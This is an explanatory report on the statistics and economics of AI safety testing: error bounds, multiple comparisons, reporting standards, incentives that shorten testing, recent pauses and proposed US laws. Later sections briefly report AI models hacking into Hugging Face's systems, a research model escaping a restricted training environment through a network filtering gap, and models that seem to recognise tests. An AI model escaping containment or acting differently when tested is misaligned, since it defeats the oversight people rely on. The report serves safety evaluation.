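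A reader who knows only the average rates can still calculate an upper limit on their standard errors. If the scenarios are a random sample, the standard error of an average rate p is at most about √(p(1 − p)/25), however many runs there were. The table applies this limit to the gaps between models, assuming that the errors in different models' rates are uncorrelated.

| Comparison | Gap, in percentage points | Largest standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
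|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Models B and C | 3.9 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Models A and C | 7.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Models C and D | 42.9 | 11.4 | 3.8 |

A gap usually has to be about two standard errors wide to count as significant. Of these four gaps, only the one between models C and D is significant in the worst case. The others may also be real if the cheating was spread over many scenarios. Results for each scenario would help to settle this. A sign test counts the scenarios in which each model cheated less and ignores ties. For a significant result, one model would have to do better in at least six scenarios and worse in none.

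### Looking at many results at once

A system card may compare two models on dozens of measures, and some will differ by chance. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one on 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company reports only that measure, readers can mistake a chance difference for a real improvement.

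The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method controls the same risk but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Chandrahas used Holm's method to correct for all 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models' MMLU scores, not only the eight between neighbours in the ranking, because unreported comparisons can also produce significant results by chance. Three of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after the correction, although each would have been if tested alone, with p-values between about 0.017 and 0.029 by the ordinary formula. Once the other 33 comparisons had passed, the smallest remaining p-value had to be no higher than 0.05/3, or 0.0167.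 It was slightly higher, so none of the three gaps counted as significant.

In a release decision, corrections for multiple comparisons can work against safety. If a developer presumes that a model is no worse than the last one and looks for declines in 20 categories, Holm's method makes each decline harder to detect, and adding categories makes it harder still. If the developer instead has to show that the model is below the limit in every category, no correction is needed. A model that exceeds the limit in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

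### Choosing the rules before the results

Kaur recommends that developers register their tests in advance, as medical researchers do with drug trials. Developers would record the harm categories, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, how they will choose prompts and the criteria for release. A developer worried that publishing this plan would help attackers could deposit a dated copy with an outside body and publish it later. Developers could still run unplanned analyses if they labelled them as such.

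The biology results for Mythos 5.2 show why this would help. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was still below its second, more serious threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

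A result for Mythos 5.1 raises the same problem. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between capable models and partly because the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic knew beforehand that the targets would be simulated. Without a rule registered before the test, readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have called a low score inconclusive too.

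### What regulators and outside evaluators ask for

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 recommends voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. In a separate statistical report, AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to define the kind of accuracy they are measuring.

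The Princeton researchers want the guide to go further and treat reliability as a goal in its own right. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. For example, two agents could both average 70% on the same 100 tasks, even if one always fails the same 30 and the other has a 30% chance of failing any task. The first agent's developer can study those 30 tasks and fix or exclude them, but the second agent's users never know when to expect a failure.

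The researchers recommend running each task several times (they used five) and reporting how much the results vary on each one. Five runs are enough to reveal an agent that often changes its behaviour, but not to rule out rare failures. An agent that passes all five runs of a task could still fail it up to 45% of the time. The researchers also ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the range of severity, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each.

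The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic's compliance framework covers, lets companies state risk estimates in words, so they can comply without publishing a failure rate that outsiders could compare with a limit.

Outside evaluators can help by publishing ranges. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. One of the triggers in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If the two measures are comparable, the central estimate is just below the trigger but the upper end is well above it. The decision then depends on how likely the higher values are, and a reader who saw only the central estimate wouldn't know to ask about them.

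Kaur finds that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's policy deal more directly with whether safe behaviour carries over to new situations than with sample sizes or how closely tests match real use. Kaur wants independent evaluators to judge a test's design as well as its results, including whether the test had enough statistical power to support the developer's claim.

### A reporting checklist

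An honest report of the assistant's test with repeated answers might read: "We tested 3,000 prompts ten times each and confirmed no failures in 30,000 answers. Our grader caught 40 of 50 planted failures. Allowing for failures the grader missed and for an assumed correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same prompt, the failure rate is below 3.5 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, for conversations like those we tested. Our limit is 1 in 100,000, so this test does not show that the assistant meets it."

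The table lists what a report should include and the mistake that each item helps to prevent.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact numbers of failures and trials | Reading "none found" as "none exist" |
| What counts as a trial, how many repeats there were and how related they are | Counting similar answers as independent evidence |
| An interval or upper bound, and the method used | Mistaking chance for a real difference |
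| The grader's misses and false alarms, with the counts behind them | Mistaking a poor grader for a safe model |
| The model version, safeguards and population of uses | Applying the result to a different product or different users |
| How often the model seemed to recognise the test | Assuming it will behave the same way in real use |
| Results by category and severity | Letting many small improvements hide a serious decline |
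| Every comparison and every failed attempt to pass | Presenting a lucky result as typical |
| The limit, sample size and stopping rule, dated before the test | Changing the standard to fit the result |

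## How cost and time pressure change release decisions

Showing that the assistant meets its limit would cost about $150,000, ten times what its developer can spend on tests. Whether a profit-seeking company would find the extra money depends on how much of the harm from a bad release it would have to bear itself.

### How much testing pays

Suppose an AI model has a probability π of containing a flaw that makes it fail at rate p. (Here π is a single probability, not the share of uses in which a prompt arrives.) Releasing a flawed model causes a total loss L, and the developer bears a share s of it. Each test costs c, and the developer releases the model if n tests find no failure. A flawed model gets through n tests with a probability of about e^(−pn), so the developer's expected cost is

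cn + πsL e^(−pn).

One more test costs c and lowers the developer's expected loss by about πsLp e^(−pn). Testing pays until the two are equal, which happens at

n = ln(πsLp/c) / p.

If πsLp is less than c, not even the first test pays for itself, and the cheapest number of tests is zero.

The table uses invented figures: a 10% chance of a flaw, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a loss of $10 billion and a cost of $1 per test.

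| Share of the loss the developer bears | Tests it would choose | Chance that a flawed model passes | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 921,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 461,000 | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| 0.1% | 230,000 | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| 0.01% | 0 | 100% | $1 billion |

A developer that bears 1% of the loss instead of all of it saves about $460,000 on tests, but the expected loss rises by $9.9 million. Nearly all of that increase falls on other people. The number of tests only halves, because it depends on the logarithm of s, the developer's share of the loss. An outsider who saw 461,000 clean tests might still be impressed, but the expected loss is c/(sp), so it grows a hundredfold.

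The company's share of the loss from an accident, s, may be small. A company worth $1 billion can pay at most a tenth of a $10 billion loss. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to one model, and an accident may damage trust in every company's products, so that other companies bear part of the loss. Losing customers raises s.

At 50 cents a test and the same 10% chance of a flaw, testing the assistant for a flaw at its limit saves the developer money only if a flawed release would cost the developer itself more than $500,000. Running the assistant's 30,000 tests would be the best choice if a flawed release would cost about $675,000, and running 300,000 would be best if it would cost about $10 million.

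This calculation assumes a single flaw with a known rate, independent tests that resemble real use, a perfect grader and a developer that cares only about its average costs. Many people who work on safety care about harm even when their employer doesn't pay for it, so real developers may test more. The calculation also leaves out the cost of repairing or abandoning the model once a flaw is found. If that cost exceeded the developer's share of the loss from the flaw, the developer would save money by not testing.

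### The price of a day

Testing also takes time. Suppose the developer can run 100,000 tests a day and each day of delay costs it $1 million. The delay adds $10 to the cost of each test. A developer that bears the whole loss would now run 681,000 tests, which would take about seven days. One that bears 1% of the loss would run 221,000, which would take just over two days, and one that bears 0.1% would not test at all.

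Competition can make each day of delay more damaging to a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He has also written that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

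A fixed launch date can also cut testing short. Suppose the assistant's developer can afford 300,000 tests and runs 30,000 a day, but has promised to launch after four days. By then it has run 120,000 tests without a failure, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5 in 100,000. If the developer is willing to launch on that result, an assistant with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of being released, instead of the 5% chance it would have with all 300,000 tests. So what the developer does by default when the evidence is incomplete matters as much as its test plan.

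### Flaws too rare to look for

The number of tests needed to find a flaw grows as 1/p, so pressure to save money most reduces the chance of finding the rarest flaws. With the invented figures, a developer that bears 1% of the loss would choose 461,000 tests for a flaw at 1 in 100,000, 2.3 million for one at 1 in a million, and none for one at 1 in 10 million, even though each flaw would cause the same $10 billion loss.

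The claim that developers drop rare categories for this reason is an inference from the formula and has not been documented. Outsiders would find the practice hard to detect, because a report that deliberately omits a category looks much like one from a developer that never thought of it.

### From months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter. They also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. Testers had only days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

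Some outside testers had more time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects published statements about access. OpenAI reports in its system card that METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini took 15 days, while METR reports three weeks.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, instead of the finished model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That may be true, but tests on a checkpoint can't reveal a flaw added by later training, so a test run without failures limits the failure rate only for the version tested. A developer could repeat some of the tests on the final version, but 3,000 clean repeats would only show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To use the earlier tests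 to support a lower rate, the developer would have to assume that the two versions behave alike.

Another complaint was about tests that involve fine-tuning, or further training. An attacker might fine-tune a model to help make a biological weapon, and OpenAI had committed to testing for this by fine-tuning models itself. According to the report, it had done so only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Without a result for a newer model, staff have to judge how much more dangerous it might be. We can only infer that cost or time was the reason, though The Decoder notes that these tests need special datasets and outside experts.

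Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient, and that no standard required fine-tuning tests. Automation is a reasonable defence of short test periods when tests can run in parallel, because a developer with enough computers could run all 921,000 tests in the first row of the table in a day. The length of a test period is therefore a poor measure of the evidence it produces. But a red team needs time to learn from its failures, and people need time to read the answers that a grader flags.

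### What outside testers are allowed to do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside groups have tested early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, some testers could use versions with fewer safeguards or read the model's reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

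Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, which it says it does to protect confidential information and check facts. Readers see only the approved reports, so they can't tell whether an unfavourable one is missing.

OpenAI ran fine-tuning tests on its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such tests, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. A review like this can catch mistakes in test design, but it doesn't add independent trials.

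### Three working days

miclchen's list gives testing times for only two models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The table compares them with some earlier models. CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI, and SecureBio is an organisation that studies biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
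| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. None of the testing times in the table is that long, though METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The list isn't representative, because it leaves out models whose developers published no duration. miclchen also compiled it with an AI model and only spot-checked the results.

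An evaluator with too little time may produce no result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop.

If a red-team campaign takes five working days, a team could run four in 20 days, each starting afresh, but couldn't finish even one in three days. With Kaur's invented success rates, each failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, so four failures would cut them by a factor of more than 6,000.

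Longer access for evaluators may become more common. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's and don't have to wait until a model is nearly ready. The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

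Evaluators without such arrangements may not be able to afford a test. Hugging Face reports that when academics, journalists and even government safety institutes try to test advanced agents, they are now limited by money before technical ability. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI made a cheaper version that skips running the agents' code, because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark. If only developers can pay for enough repeated runs, outsiders will struggle to check their results.

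### When more testing isn't worth the wait

Delaying a release can also hurt people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei argues that withholding AI would deprive people of similar advances. The incentive formula leaves out the harm from delay. A regulator that counted only the harm from bad releases would demand too much testing of a model that could save lives.

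Running more tests also helps little if the tests don't resemble real use. Suppose 90% of possible flaws would never appear in the developer's tests because they affect conversations that the tests leave out. With the earlier figures and full responsibility for the loss, the developer would choose about 691,000 tests, and the expected loss from undetectable flaws would still be $900 million. Reducing the undetectable share from 90% to 80% would be worth about $100 million, far more than any number of extra tests of the same kind. A developer could therefore be acting responsibly if it spent less on repeating tests and more on making them realistic.

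### Slowing down in 2026

Cost and time pressure don't always determine release decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes two reasons for caution. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Then early results suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

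OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With a fixed supply of computing, the company could do about 17% less of that work for as long as the monitoring continues.

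The pause came when investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Quarterly revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect later releases but that the company still expected to launch new models soon. Some commentators suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for disappointing training runs, and outsiders had little evidence to settle the question.

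In September, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. These pauses show that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes slow down after an incident. They are weaker evidence that it will spend more time looking for flaws that haven't yet caused an incident.

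Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but by November it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. CEO Dario Amodei writes that the delay was not a response to an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

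### Waiting periods

Amodei's November essay also proposes a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend it. The aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development beyond human control. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait restricts a company's internal use of the model and doesn't by itself delay a public release or require any tests.

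A mandatory 14-day wait could still make each day of testing cheaper, because no company would fall behind the others by testing while they all wait. At 100,000 automated tests a day, 14 days would allow 1.4 million, more than any developer in the first table would choose. But 14 days include only ten working days, half of what the EU's code considers appropriate for outside evaluation.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait badly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits would delay it by only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should slow down much more, whatever its competitors do. His calculation leaves out whether testers could use the waits to prevent such a disaster. But his criticism does identify a real weakness in voluntary waits, because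 a company that bears the cost alone has a reason to keep them short. The Straits Times likewise attributes the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to investor pressure. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

### Making developers bear more of the loss

Legal liability raises s, the developer's share of the loss. In the first table, raising s from 1% to 100% doubles the number of tests and cuts the expected loss a hundredfold. But liability can't make a company pay more than it has unless the law also requires insurance. Victims also still have to show which model caused the harm.

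Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. He also argues that liability isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because he thinks liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

A court would have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the invented example, applying this rule to each additional test would require 921,000 tests. Liability could also discourage testing if developers feared that victims would use the results against them in court.

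Reputation can raise s without a law. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that recruits may exaggerate to fit in. He also objects that a leading company encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practices.

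### Making evidence cheaper

Public funding can lower c, the price of a test. In the invented example, a subsidy that cut the developer's cost per test from $1 to 10 cents would lead any developer already willing to test to run about 230,000 more tests. A public body that ran the tests itself could do more, because it would count the whole loss and choose the number of tests in the first row of the table. It would still need early access to the model and enough time to test it.

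Sharing results could also help evaluators learn more from the same budgets. Hugging Face notes that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test, then publish only an average score. It recommends publishing full results in a common format so others can build on them. If four groups each gave the assistant 30,000 different realistic prompts and found no failures, pooling their results would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 10 in 100,000 to 2.5 in 100,000. If all four used the same prompts, the gain could be much smaller.

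A legal minimum test period, like a waiting period, would lower the cost of each day of delay. But a developer could run 500 tests and then do nothing until the period ended. A rule based on the strength of the evidence, such as one requiring an upper bound below an agreed limit, would be harder to satisfy without real testing.

### The bills before Congress

Earlier in 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory technical testing of the most advanced models, based on the way the US regulates aircraft. The investor David Sacks objected that this would create "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026). One concern is that large companies can use such rules to keep out smaller rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to favour rules that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. Exempting small companies protects competition, but they also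 have less to lose in a lawsuit, so they bear a smaller share of a large loss. An exemption makes most sense when it depends on what a model can do rather than on its developer's size.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

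| Bill | Who would test | Rules for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The model must meet government safety standards |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, also required independent audits and incident reports, and developers' duties depended on their size. The sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

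The MONITOR Act would shift the burden of proof the most, because a developer couldn't release its model without approval. But this would work only if the regulator also refused approval when tests were too small to detect the failures it wanted to prevent.

The SAFE AI Act would affect all three parts of the incentive. Government testing would reduce the developer's costs. Liability for unintended actions against third parties would increase the developer's share of the loss, and the safety standards would put more of the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which might reduce the pressure to release first.

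The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect, longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.
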